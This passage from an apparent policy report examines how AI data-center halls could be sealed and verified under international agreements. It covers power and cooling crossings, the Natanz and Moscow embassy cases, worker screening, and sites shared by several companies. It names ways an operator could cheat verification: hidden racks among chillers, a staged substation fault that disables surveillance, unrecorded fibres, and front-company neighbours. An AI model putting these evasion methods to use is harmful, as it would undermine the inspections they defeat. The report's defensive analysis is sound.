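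A metal cold plate sits on each chip, and a pump pushes coolant through it. The warm coolant leaves the rack and reaches a heat exchanger, where it flows along one side of thin metal walls while water flows along the other. Heat passes through the metal without the two liquids mixing. The plates, the coolant loop and the heat exchanger can all stand inside the hall, so nothing has crossed its boundary yet.

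The water on the other side of the heat exchanger, usually called facility water, does cross the seal. It leaves the hall warm through one set of pipes and comes back cool through another. Outside, a chiller removes heat from the water the way a refrigerator does. In an air-cooled chiller, the kind at Abilene, fans pull outdoor air over the coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to a second loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower and loses the heat by evaporation.

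This last stage has to be outdoors because the heat has to end up in the atmosphere. Water can carry an Abilene building's 103 MW away through pipes, but air that warms by 10 °C would have to flow at about 8,500 cubic metres per second. At an air speed of 3 metres per second, the intakes alone would need about 2,800 square metres of opening, which is a third of the building's wall area if the walls are 10 metres high. The exhausts would need the same area again, leaving the building effectively unsealed. Epoch AI also says that at this power density, an operator can't just blow air out of the sides of the building.

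Some of the cooling water may also leave the campus. The City of South Bend's *Amazon Data Services, Inc Industrial Discharge Permit* describes a site that has chillers, pumps and cooling units and uses cooling water from April to September. It specifies a sampling point near a road junction.

### How power reaches the racks

Electricity arrives on high-voltage lines from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both. Epoch AI describes Abilene as starting with on-site gas and adding a grid connection to increase its supply. A substation lowers the voltage and divides the power among the buildings. Feeder cables run to transformers beside or inside each building, which lower the voltage again. Switchgear then distributes the power, and batteries carry the load while backup generators start. The current runs along bars or cables to the racks, where power supplies convert it to the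 low direct voltage that chips use.

Only metal conductors need to cross the boundary of the hall, but their number depends on where the last transformer stands. Outdoor transformers need many more openings than medium-voltage feeders do, because delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current and therefore more cable. Moving the transformers indoors would reduce the number of crossings but would also bring their heat and their technicians inside the boundary. Batteries and switchgear often have their own rooms between the outer wall and the data hall, and these rooms are inside the boundary only if the seal is on the outer wall.

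Gas turbines and diesel generators can't sensibly go inside a sealed space, because they need air to burn their fuel and somewhere to send the exhaust. There can be hundreds of them. According to Epoch AI, the plans for one site in Project Rainier, Amazon's group of data centers for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel-fired emergency generators. In *Notice of Decision*, a permit for one of Amazon's two sites at New Carlisle, Indiana, Jenny Acker (2025) approved 234 such generators on behalf of the state regulator. Epoch AI's slightly higher count may come from another permit.

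The 234 generators have a capacity of 2,750 kW each, or about 640 MW in total. The permit also covers 14 smaller generators, some of which serve a water treatment system and separate buildings for administration, logistics and security. It lists 257 diesel tanks, which together hold up to 1.66 million gallons (6.3 million litres). At full load, each large generator would empty its own tank in about a day and a half. To keep all 234 running after that, the site would need about five road tankers of fuel an hour.

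### Bringing the plant inside the boundary

An operator could include all the external plant by using the site fence as the boundary. At Abilene the fence is only slightly longer than the walls of the eight buildings, but a boundary at the fence would have no roof because the chillers need open air above them. The operator would also have to let in many people who have no reason to go near the computers, such as chiller technicians, generator mechanics, electricians and fuel drivers.

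These people come often, even to equipment that rarely runs. Amazon said it had applied for 911 generators across its two New Carlisle campuses, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*. Each runs for about ten hours a year on average, mostly for tests and maintenance. That is about 9,100 engine-hours a year, or an average of 25 a day, so somebody is probably working on a generator most days.

Some visitors work for other organisations. In North Carolina, Amazon Web Services and the utility Duke Energy have both applied to run diesel generators at a planned campus of 21 buildings. Rives and Bennett (2026) report 649 generators in total, about 31 per building. Public officials also need access, and the Indiana permit has a standard condition on inspection and entry.

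The plant also changes after it opens. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) covers two new generators and changes to existing ones at the second New Carlisle site, which received its operating permit only in May 2025. The local radio station WVPE (2026) reported that the same regulator had found two generators rated at 1,600 kW where it had approved 1,500 kW models. Amazon blamed an administrative error, and the state took no legal action. The discrepancy was minor for an air regulator, but a verifier that kept a register of all the plant inside the boundary would regularly find others like it and have to investigate each one.

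Even with a boundary this wide, the site still needs power, gas, water and diesel from outside. The backup generators can't replace the grid for long. Epoch AI explains that US law imposes major permitting requirements on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that amount within a few hours.

### Making the crossings safe

The alternative is to seal only the halls and leave the plant in an outer area with a guarded fence. Some SCIFs have a similar fenced compound around the secure room. Crews can then replace a transformer or repair a chiller without coming near the computers. But somebody has to secure every point where a pipe or cable crosses the seal, and the halls still depend on equipment outside it.

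Objects are fairly easy to stop. Cables fill most of the hole they pass through, and builders can pack the rest with fire-resistant material and add bars where a gap is too large. Water pipes are wide enough to smuggle things through. A pipe 60 cm across has more than four times the 96 square inches above which the SCIF specification requires bars in an air duct. Nobody could climb through it while water flows at 2.5 metres per second, but somebody could when crews drain it for repairs. A welded grille inside the pipe would probably be enough, with seals on the joints and hatches where somebody could open the pipe. The heat exchanger at the end is another obstacle because its channels are typically only a few millimetres wide.

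If the heat exchanger is inside the hall, the people who clean or repair it also have to go in. Putting it in a service corridor outside the seal lets them stay out, but the coolant loop then crosses the boundary instead of the facility water, possibly through many more pipes. An operator could ease this trade-off by building a separate room for the heat exchangers, with one door to the corridor and a solid wall towards the racks. The sealing scheme would have to cover this room separately, since anyone in it would be only a wall away from the computers.

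A verifier also has to consider computers that were never in the hall. An operator could hide undeclared racks in a container among the chillers and generators, power them from the same substation and cool them with the same water. Seals on the hall doors would not reveal this. One per cent of Abilene's IT power is about 8 MW, enough for 56 racks.

Meters could help to find them. A verifier could measure the electricity that enters each hall and compare the total with what the site takes from the grid and its turbines. Nearly all the electricity that enters a hall leaves it as heat, so the verifier could also check the electricity meters against the flow and temperature rise of the facility water, allowing for any heat that leaves through the air ducts. However, a site's cooling and other overhead use a lot of power, and the amount varies with the weather, so an extra 8 MW could easily go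 unnoticed. The verifier would have to meter the chillers and pumps separately or walk through the external plant. The plant can therefore stay outside the seal, but the verifier still has to inspect it.

Pipes, cables and water can also carry signals, so information could leave a hall along a connection that is only supposed to carry power or heat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes several remedies, including filters, breaks in conductive paths like those in some SCIF pipes, and sensors that monitor for unexpected signals. These remedies go at or near the point where the connection crosses the seal, so nobody has to seal the transformer or chiller at the other end. The remedies themselves do need protection against tampering.

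Few commercial sites are likely to have such protection today. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, found that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations (stray signals) outside classified environments.

Control cables need a separate decision, because their purpose is to carry data. Chillers and pumps have to respond when the computers work harder, and the obvious way to do this is to connect the hall and the plant by a network. An operator who wanted fewer data connections could instead control the chillers using temperature sensors on the returning water, outside the wall. The plant would react a little later, and engineers would have to check that the delay was acceptable.

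### When the power or cooling fails

Careful work on the crossings cannot keep a hall running if its chillers or substation stop. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that attacks on power and cooling systems can cause a loss of service. If cooling fails, the computers have to shut down almost at once. In a 100 kW rack holding 50 litres of water-based coolant, for example, the liquid warms by 10 °C roughly every 20 seconds once the flow stops.

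A power cut is expensive for the operator. The verifier has less reason to worry about the lost computing, since a computer without power can't break an agreement. But a power cut may also switch off the verifier's cameras and electronic seals, and it gives repair crews a reason to open doors in a hurry. An operator who wanted an hour without surveillance could arrange a fault at its own substation. The verifier's equipment therefore needs its own batteries, ideally inside enclosures that show tampering. Simple metal seals have an advantage because they need no power.

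Israel's attack on Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, on 13 June 2025 shows what can happen when a well-protected hall has an exposed power supply. Later that day the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in *Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* that the attack had destroyed several above-ground facilities, including part of an enrichment plant, the electrical substation, the main power supply building, the emergency power supply and the backup generators. He had no indication of a physical attack on the underground cascade hall, but said the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges there. He gave the same assessment three days later in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

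The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran* (2025) then revised that account, reporting that further analysis of satellite images had found signs of direct impacts on the underground halls as well. The public statements don't show whether the power cut broke many centrifuges or very few. In March 2026 Dawn quoted the agency as saying that the underground plant had been "severely damaged in the June conflict", which doesn't separate the effects of the power cut from those of the direct impacts. The agency could not inspect the machines during the attacks; according to a later IAEA report (2025), its updates relied on commercial satellite images.

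Natanz is good evidence that putting a hall underground doesn't protect its operation if the equipment that powers it stays on the surface. The attack destroyed the main and backup power supplies together, and a backup is only useful if it survives whatever destroys the main supply. The hundreds of generators at New Carlisle are a sensible precaution against a grid failure, but they are much less useful against an attack on the site itself.

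The attack is poor evidence about seals, because nobody was trying to carry anything through an opening and a sealed enclosure around the substation would not have stopped a bomb. Inspection suffered because the inspectors lost access. Iran has not let them return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in June 2025, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA complains of a "loss of continuity of knowledge", which even an intact seal can't prevent if nobody can check it.

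A data hall would probably survive a power cut better than a centrifuge hall, because chips have no fast-spinning parts and their owners already plan for interruptions. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures at the largest sites as daily and sometimes hourly events, and say operators need checkpoints, or saved copies of a training run's progress, to get past them. After a short power cut, a developer might lose the work since the last checkpoint. A destroyed substation is far worse, since manufacturers build large transformers to order and a replacement can take a year or more.

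The external plant mainly needs ordinary physical protection, including a guarded fence, secure control systems, spare parts, and backups far enough from the main supply that one attack is unlikely to destroy both. None of this requires sealing the plant, so an operator can reasonably seal the halls and leave the chillers and substations outside, provided it treats the points where pipes and cables cross the seal and accepts that a determined attacker could still stop the computers.

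### The gap in the new US standard

The US government has begun to write security standards for AI data centers, but its first draft does not cover whether to keep the cooling plant and substations outside the seal. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a workshop on architecture, security and emerging standards for 22 and 23 July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, followed on 27 July, with comments due by 25 September. It covers only the "computing environment", meaning access, management, computation and data storage for AI work.

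Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a companion effort. As of early October 2026, NIST does not appear to have published anything from it. The draft also uses "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably, so an operator could truthfully but misleadingly claim to follow NIST's draft recommendations for AI data centers without having done anything about its substations.

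The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the missing parts, physical security and protection for the plant's control systems, become more important when the adversary is a sophisticated state. Until the companion effort publishes something, an operator planning a sealed hall would have to adapt the SCIF specification. That specification assumes that electricity enters at a single point, but the building may need dozens of feeders.

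## How can thousands of builders, staff and contractors be admitted?

Most people who ever work on an AI campus are there to build it. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe (2025) counted about 2,000 people a day in March 2025 and expected nearly 5,000. Epoch AI estimated around 3,000 that July. In early August, Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) gave more than 5,600. AP reported more than 6,000 in September, and w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reported that the company was crediting 7,000 by November. Either the site hired very quickly that summer or Epoch AI's source counted differently. Most of these figures probably come from Crusoe, which has some interest in looking like a large employer.

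Far fewer people stay to run the site, but estimates of how many vary widely. In January 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 permanent jobs at Abilene and Crusoe's forecast of more than 100. Those figures predate work on the last six buildings. Texas Standard gives about 300, while Oracle told AP that the campus and a nearby expansion would have nearly 1,700.

Other campuses follow the same pattern. The Indiana Citizen reports that New Carlisle has fewer than 2,000 residents and that more than twice that number of workers passed through daily at the height of construction. That probably means about 4,000 workers. Amazon had hired about 1,000 people at the data center by June 2026, according to WVPE's *Amazon touts jobs as public continues to sour on data centers* (2026). For Hyperion in Louisiana, a July 2026 state announcement on EIN Presswire, *Meta Commits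 More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, forecasts 7,500 construction jobs at the peak and about 1,000 permanent ones. Meta's planned 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana, should need more than 4,000 builders and then about 300 staff, according to BIC Magazine's *Turner Construction selected as a contractor*. Depending on the site and on whose estimate is right, construction brings in from four to more than twenty times as many people as operation.

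### Building beside running halls

Builders on a large campus are still working when the first computers start, which makes admission much harder. One Abilene building was already running in September 2025, when AP counted more than 6,000 workers commuting to the site. In March, WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion after OpenAI backs away* (2026) reported that Crusoe had completed two of the eight buildings and was still working on the other six. By April, Epoch AI estimated that four were running, so some halls may start up before the developer calls the building finished.

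Construction and operation will overlap for years. Crusoe is adding two buildings for Microsoft next door, with thousands more construction jobs, and expects to power the first in mid-2027 (Crusoe, 2026). Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the new site will reach its planned capacity in the last quarter of 2027. By then, builders will have worked beside running halls for more than two years. Construction and operation will also overlap at New Carlisle, where Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* projects that IT power will grow from 1,037 MW to 1,925 MW by early 2028.

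Each building on a campus therefore needs its own handover from construction to sealing, with a final inspection, new locks and a temporary fence between it and the crews next door. Some builders will still have to come back through that fence to connect shared power lines or cooling pipes. The handover date also affects what can be stolen, because before a hall holds trained models, a dishonest electrician can steal equipment or plant a device but cannot take a model.

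### Controlling what the builders leave behind

The SCIF rules require a government project to have a construction security plan, which sets out who may work where and which materials must be watched. The precautions are stricter abroad, where a builder may be working for a foreign intelligence service. Cleared American technicians watch the uncleared workers. They inspect materials on arrival, or pick them at random from a supplier's ordinary stock so that nobody can tamper in advance with a beam meant for a particular room. The materials are then shipped and stored under guard. Before the accrediting official approves the room, inspectors compare the finished work with the plan.

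Abilene's construction was organised around speed. According to Bernstein's *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (2026), three prime contractors reported directly to Crusoe, and work started in late July 2024, five months after the team came together. Two of the three also designed much of what they built. Requiring official approval of the design before any contract was awarded would probably have delayed the whole project, because the contractors were still producing the drawings after they joined.

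Random selection also works badly for much of a campus's equipment, because manufacturers build transformers and switchgear to order and know where each unit is going. It is fine for gypsum board and ordinary cable. At Abilene, a subsidiary of the electrical contractor Rosendin made 60 per cent of the electrical infrastructure off site, which Bernstein presents as a way to reduce labour on site. This helps security because fewer electricians have to come through the gate, but somebody then has to watch the factory and the lorries too. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the US think tank IAPS, lists tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation among the neglected threats to AI data centers.

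Size causes the most difficulty at the final inspection. If a team could examine 500 square metres of floor a day, along with the surrounding walls and ceiling, one Abilene building of 45,000 square metres would take 90 working days. This rate is an assumption, and a serious search for hidden electronics could be much slower. Eight teams could inspect the buildings in parallel, but the owner would still have to leave each building idle for months or let the inspectors work around the people installing computers.

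### The embassy in Moscow

The new US embassy in Moscow shows how badly a late search for listening devices can go. Soviet workers started on the office building in 1979 and cast its concrete columns and beams in their own plants, where no American could watch. US officials assumed they could find and remove any devices later. By 1985 the Americans had found devices built into the structure itself, and they stopped the work and sent the Soviet builders away.

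The unfinished building then stood unused for years while officials argued over whether it could be made safe. President Reagan recommended demolition in 1988. The government chose a cheaper plan, in which cleared American workers removed the top two of the eight floors and built four new ones with materials shipped from the United States. The building opened in 2000, 21 years after construction began, and the rebuilding cost more than $200 million. The embassy used the lower floors for less sensitive work.

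An AI company that hires American contractors in Texas is in a much better position than the State Department was, because its builders don't work for its main adversary. Foreign inspectors lack this advantage if a state builds its own campus and invites them in later, because the party they are checking has designed, cast and wired the structure they depend on. They could look for a hidden fibre duct or an undeclared room, but they couldn't insist on replacing the top floors. It would be far better for them to visit during construction, as IAEA inspectors do at reactors before the concrete sets. At Abilene and New Carlisle, it is already too late to do this for the halls now running.

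The embassy comparison exaggerates the danger of slow hidden transmitters and understates the danger of unrecorded fibres. A tiny transmitter could carry a conversation out of an office, but the files of a large trained model take up a terabyte or more, as IAPS points out. Sending one terabyte would take about 25 years at 10 kilobits per second, or about three months at a megabit per second. A slow device is therefore a poor way to steal a model, though it could quickly send out an encryption key or password that makes the model easier to steal by other means. A builder could lay an unrecorded fibre among thousands of legitimate ones, and it would be fast enough to carry the model out.

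### Vetting at the speed of construction

Getting a US security clearance takes too long for a workforce that grows as fast as Abilene's. In early 2025 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, took about eight months on average to process a Top Secret case and had more than 200,000 investigations pending. Abilene's workforce grew from 2,000 to 7,000 in the eight months between March and November of that year. Most of the new workers would have had to apply before March to have a clearance by the time they started.

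A single campus would add only 7,000 cases to the roughly two million investigations the agency handles each year, although many of those are simpler than a clearance. Ten such campuses, each replacing its whole workforce once during construction, would add 140,000 cases, a significant load for an agency with a queue of 200,000.

A company can get security clearances for its builders only if a government agency sponsors them, normally because the work involves classified information. Commercial checks of identity, immigration status and criminal record can take just a few days, but they would rarely catch a foreign agent with a clean past.

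SCIF builders inside the United States mostly need citizenship or protected status rather than a security clearance. A campus could plausibly meet that standard, though Epoch AI considers it hard to vet thousands of builders from several organisations. Rosendin alone had about 1,800 tradespeople at Abilene at its peak and drew its West Texas crews from 37 states.

The strictest checks make most sense for the crews who work in a building last. They lay fibre, install locks and cameras, and connect the racks, so they have many more chances to interfere with the computers than the larger crews who pour foundations or bolt steel together. The operator would also need a list of who worked in each hall, so that it could trace a suspicious cable years later. Escorts can cover occasional visitors, but each can properly watch only a few people at a time, so a large crew would still need vetting.

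### How many lanes does the gate need?

The number of lanes a gate needs is the number of people multiplied by the time it takes to check each one, divided by the time available. If 5,000 people arrive within an hour and each check takes 15 seconds, checking them all takes 75,000 seconds. One lane provides 3,600 seconds an hour, so the site needs 20.8 lanes, rounded up to 21.

| Time per person | 5,000 people in one hour | 7,000 people in one hour | 5,000 people over three hours |
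|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 lanes | 10 lanes | 3 lanes |
| 15 seconds | 21 lanes | 30 lanes | 7 lanes |
| 30 seconds | 42 lanes | 59 lanes | 14 lanes |
| 60 seconds | 84 lanes | 117 lanes | 28 lanes |

These figures are minimums because they assume that people arrive at an even rate. If half of the 5,000 arrive in the last 15 minutes before the shift, 21 lanes can admit only 1,260 of them by the start. The other 1,240 will still be in the queue, and the last of them will get in about 15 minutes late.

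If a fifth of the workers carry toolboxes and each toolbox takes two minutes to search, the average screening time per worker rises from 15 seconds to 39 and the site needs 55 lanes. An operator could avoid much of this searching by keeping tools on the site, but would still have to check replacement tools and batteries as they arrive.

Vehicles are harder to screen. With two people in each car, 5,000 workers bring 2,500 cars. Giving each car a 30-second look requires another 21 lanes, and searching each for three minutes requires 125. If guards give every car the quick look and search a random one in 20 for three minutes, 28 lanes are enough. Traffic at Abilene is already bad. In *Inside the Start of Project Stargate—and the Startup Powering It*, Brown describes cars slowing to a crawl at a shift change as several hundred workers drove off the site.

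Buses would be an improvement because workers could leave their cars outside the fence. HotHardware's *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject* reports that one bus operator near Hyperion expanded its fleet from 40 coaches to 102 to shuttle workers. At 50 seats each, 102 coaches could carry about 5,100 people in one trip. Guards could check badges as people board, and buses that stay on a guarded loop wouldn't need a full search on every trip.

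A company spending tens of billions of dollars on a site could manage all of these numbers, and stadiums search bigger crowds. The more serious limitation is that a 15-second badge check confirms a person's identity but doesn't detect a memory card in a boot. An operator worried about theft would also want to search people when they leave at the end of the shift.

### Does a large workforce defeat sealing?

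Sealing the fence is mostly pointless during construction if thousands of people have to cross it every day. Their number is a weaker objection to sealing the halls after they open, because few of them have any reason to go inside.

Many of the permanent jobs are outside the halls. Crusoe's forecast of more than 100 permanent jobs at Abilene included turbine operators and maintenance workers as well as data center technicians. Even if all 300 staff in Texas Standard's estimate arrived at the halls within one hour, two lanes could check their badges at 15 seconds each, and ten lanes could search each person for two minutes. An operator could also realistically vet 300 or even 1,000 people thoroughly if it knows months ahead whom it will need.

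However, hardware at the largest sites fails daily, so technicians enter the halls all the time, and replacing a generation of chips would bring back large installation crews. Staff turnover also brings in new people who need vetting. Amazon's one-year training programme at New Carlisle has just produced 58 graduates, and WVPE interviewed two who had started without a technical background. A year is longer than the average Top Secret investigation takes, so an operator could start trainees on equipment outside the halls and let them in once their vetting is complete. The low headcount also doesn't protect against a device that a builder hid before the hall opened.

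A verifier may prefer a large workforce, because every worker is a possible witness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six possible layers of verification. They expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until there is much more research, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could provide some assurance with little preparation. They are less sure how well either would work, since whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well they lie.

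The chance that someone reports a violation can be calculated in the same way as for random seal checks. If each person who knows about the violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, 300 such people give a 95 per cent chance of at least one report, but 20 give only 18 per cent. People on the site who don't know about it don't add to this chance. Nor are the decisions to report independent, because a state that threatens one potential whistleblower threatens all of them, and it would presumably choose loyal people for the secret part of the work.

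What witnesses could report also depends on their jobs. Builders could reveal an undeclared hall, a false wall or a cable that doesn't appear on the drawings. They wouldn't know which model the computers trained a year later, and neither would most technicians who replace failed parts. The engineers who run the training would know, but they are a much smaller group and may not work on the campus.

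An operator that admits only a few carefully vetted people to its halls reduces the risk of theft, but it also excludes most of the people who might talk to an inspector. In return, a verifier could ask for concessions such as the right to choose staff for private interviews and a complete list of the contractors who built each hall. Former builders are especially useful because they now work for other employers and have less to lose by talking. At a campus built by crews from 37 states, the verifier would need the contractor list before the crews dispersed.

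## What changes when several companies share a campus or a building?

Several companies often share responsibility for an AI data center, whereas a reactor has one operator responsible for the whole site. One company may own the building and another the computers, while a third runs its models on them. Any of them might be able to refuse a new lock or an inspector's visit, so a verifier needs to know what each company controls before it can seal anything.

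### Four ownership arrangements

- One company owns the site and the computers and uses them itself. Its managers can close a door or admit an inspector on their own authority.
- A developer builds a campus and leases all of it to one tenant.
- Several tenants lease separate buildings on one campus. Each controls its own walls, but they may share roads, gates, substations or fibre routes.
- Several tenants share one building, and each has its own data hall or cage. A cage is part of a hall that the landlord has fenced off, typically with steel mesh.

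Leasing is common even among hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing networks. DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026) estimates that ten leading hyperscalers leased about one-third of their live capacity at the end of 2025. Microsoft leased around 40 per cent, Amazon Web Services 30, Google 20 and Meta 12, while Oracle and CoreWeave leased nearly everything. The leased share is about 44 per cent for capacity under construction or committed. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts the leased share of live capacity higher, at slightly above 40 per cent.

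The two firms disagree about the trend. DC Byte found that the leased share had nearly doubled in eight years. But Synergy's 2018 figure, which appears in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*, was already about 45 per cent, which would mean the share has fallen slightly since then. The firms probably count different companies or classify leases differently.

Neither firm separates AI from other computing, or leases of whole buildings from leases of space in shared ones. The second distinction matters more for sealing, because a tenant with a building to itself can be almost as isolated as an owner. Oracle, for example, leases nearly all its capacity but has eight buildings to itself at Abilene.

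### Whose consent would Abilene need?

In October 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings at Abilene, and that a single large company had leased all the space. Investment funds managed by Blue Owl sponsor the project with Primary Digital Infrastructure. Crusoe (2025) later extended the venture to all eight buildings. Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI uses them.

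The leases are private, so the table below is based on what commercial leases usually provide and what each company would have reason to demand.

| Act | One company owns and uses everything | Oracle's buildings at Abilene | Shared building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an outside door | The owner | Crusoe, and Oracle if it uses the door | The landlord and every tenant that uses the door |
| Admit an inspector | The owner | Crusoe at the gate, Oracle in the halls, probably OpenAI | The landlord, the inspected tenant, and any neighbour whose equipment is in view |
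| Shut down a hall | The owner | Oracle and OpenAI, with Crusoe's help on power and cooling | The landlord and every tenant in the hall |
| Open a rack | The owner | Oracle, and OpenAI if its model is on the machines | The tenant that owns the rack, and its customer |

In every case the fire authority also has a say over exits. Separate buildings on one campus work much like Oracle's, except that the tenants may also have to agree on shared gates and roads.

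Shutting down one hall at Abilene could affect the other halls in the same building, because Crusoe designed each building to run its chips on a single network. If a training run uses several halls, OpenAI may have to stop or rearrange the whole run when a verifier closes one of those halls.

Repair crews also have to be able to get in during an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes a winter outage that lasted several days and took several buildings offline by disrupting their liquid cooling. Crews can't wait for several companies to approve breaking a seal, so a sealing agreement would have to settle beforehand who may break one and who must record it.

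The number of parties varies across the other Stargate sites. Epoch AI expects Oracle to own the hardware at five of the seven, but those five have four different developers. In Milam County, Texas, SoftBank will own the hardware, and its subsidiary SB Energy is building and operating the site, so one corporate group could give most of the consents.

Microsoft's arrival next door turned Abilene into a site with several tenants in separate buildings. According to Crusoe, the new campus will have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, its own cooling and a 900 MW power plant. ServerNews' *Microsoft получит 700 МВт в ИИ ЦОД Crusoe* relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft is leasing about 700 MW, which fits Crusoe's figures. OpenAI's side has a separate 350 MW power plant.

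Because the campuses share so little equipment, a verifier could draw one boundary around Oracle's buildings and another around Microsoft's. A single fence around both would be worse, since it would put Microsoft's builders and staff inside the boundary that protects OpenAI's work. With two boundaries, the verifier would still need to watch the strip of land between them. Crusoe works on both sides, so a lorry could carry racks from one campus to the other without passing a public gate, and a buried fibre could join computers that the tenants had declared separately. Microsoft also holds about 27 per cent of its neighbour OpenAI, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

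When several companies share a site, a verifier has more records to compare. The law firm Husch Blackwell advised Crusoe on structuring electricity sales to the tenants at Abilene. If Oracle declared less computing than it had, its declaration might not match Crusoe's electricity invoices. This check is useful against a dishonest company but much weaker against a government that can give orders to both companies.

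### Inside a shared building

In a typical colocation building, everyone enters through the same lobby, where the landlord's guards check badges. Deliveries arrive at a common loading dock and often wait in a storage room until the tenant collects them. The data halls open off shared corridors. A large tenant may have a hall to itself, while smaller ones have cages or only a few locked racks.

The landlord's cooling plant and power rooms usually serve several tenants. Each tenant's fibres run to a "meet-me room", where tenants can connect to network companies' cables and to each other. Landlords and network technicians need regular access to this room.

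| Shared part | If one tenant closed it | What that tenant can control instead |
|---|---|---|
| Main entrance | Neighbours couldn't reach their computers | The door of its own hall or cage |
| Loading dock | Neighbours would get no new equipment or spare parts | Checks on its own deliveries |
| Cooling plant | Neighbours' computers would overheat | Valves and meters on its own branch |
| Power rooms | Neighbours would lose power or maintenance | Breakers and meters on its own circuits |
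| Meet-me room | Neighbours would lose their network connections | Its own fibres and a locked cabinet |

An intact seal on a cage door is evidence that nobody opened the door, but only weak evidence that nobody got into the cage another way. Somebody outside may be able to unbolt a panel or push a cable through the mesh, and some cages are open at the top or have a gap beneath a raised floor, so an inspector has to check every side. A hall with solid walls from the true floor to the true ceiling is much better, because its openings are few enough to list and the neighbours can't see in.

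A seal on either enclosure can't show what the computers inside were doing, or whether the tenant has more computers elsewhere in the building, perhaps in a cage that a subsidiary rents under another name. To check for extra computers, a verifier would need the landlord's full list of tenants and their power use, which the neighbours may regard as a business secret.

The owner of a valuable model also worries that an intelligence service could rent the next cage through a front company. The front company's technicians would have a legitimate reason to spend whole nights a metre from the owner's racks, and lobby guards wouldn't stop them because their badges would be valid.

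Existing standards offer little guidance on shared campuses or buildings. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its 2026 gap analysis to data centers that train frontier models and have one owner and one tenant. It found that the most common security standards were not designed even for this simple case. It left other ownership models for later work and warned that the problem becomes "fractal" as more of them are included.

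### How agencies share a SCIF

US intelligence agencies share secure rooms under rules that put one of them in charge. The Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016) distinguish the host, which already runs the room, from the tenant, which wants to use it. Both sign an agreement setting out the purpose and each side's responsibilities. The host keeps control of security unless both approve a transfer. The tenant must accept the host's accreditation and normally pays for any modifications it needs.

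To share a SCIF, agencies fill in a short ODNI form, the *SCIF Co-Utilization or Joint-Utilization Request*, with the room numbers, any waivers and an end date. They also state whether the tenant will use its own computers or the host's. If the tenant will use the host's, they must say whether software will keep the data separate, and give a detailed justification if the data will be mixed.

Not everyone in a shared SCIF has permission to see every programme, so the host and tenant must have procedures to keep people from material they aren't allowed to see. Any controlled room they set up inside the SCIF must also meet the SCIF's requirements.

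Much of this would suit a company that leases a whole hall in somebody else's building. The landlord, as host, would secure the outer shell, the tenant would control the hall, and a signed agreement would list every shared part and who is responsible for it. The comparison is weaker on trust, because agencies that share a SCIF work for the same government and follow the same rules, whereas colocation tenants may be rivals or strangers. A verifier also can't simply accept the host's accreditation, because the host may be helping the tenant cheat.

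SCIFs in commercial buildings are a closer match, since the landlord is an ordinary property company. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) advises tenants to check whether they need the landlord's consent for alterations, and landlords to settle who pays for them and whether the tenant must restore the space afterwards. The lawyers say a 2025 update to the SCIF rules requires radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors. Adding it to an existing room may cost more than completely rebuilding the room, and the tenant can't work there while the shielding is being added.

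They also put accreditation at 12 to 18 months, while Crusoe built and powered the first two Abilene buildings in under a year. A tenant that sought a similar approval after signing its lease could therefore wait longer for it than the developer took to build the halls. Agreeing on the walls, inspections and emergency rules before construction would be far easier.

### How chemical inspectors protect unrelated secrets

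The Chemical Weapons Convention allows international inspectors into private factories, where most of the work may have nothing to do with weapons. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore divides a site into three levels. A "unit" is the set of equipment that produces, processes or consumes a chemical. A "plant" is a relatively self-contained area or building with one or more units. A "plant site" is one or more plants "under one operational control", together with shared offices, workshops, utilities and warehouses.

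The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors stronger rights in a plant than on the site around it. It lists chemicals in three schedules, based roughly on their commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare (UK government, 2016). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for US companies, gives the default rules for declared sites. For Schedule 2 chemicals, inspectors have unimpeded access to the plant, but access to the rest of the site is "managed", which means the inspected side can negotiate limits.

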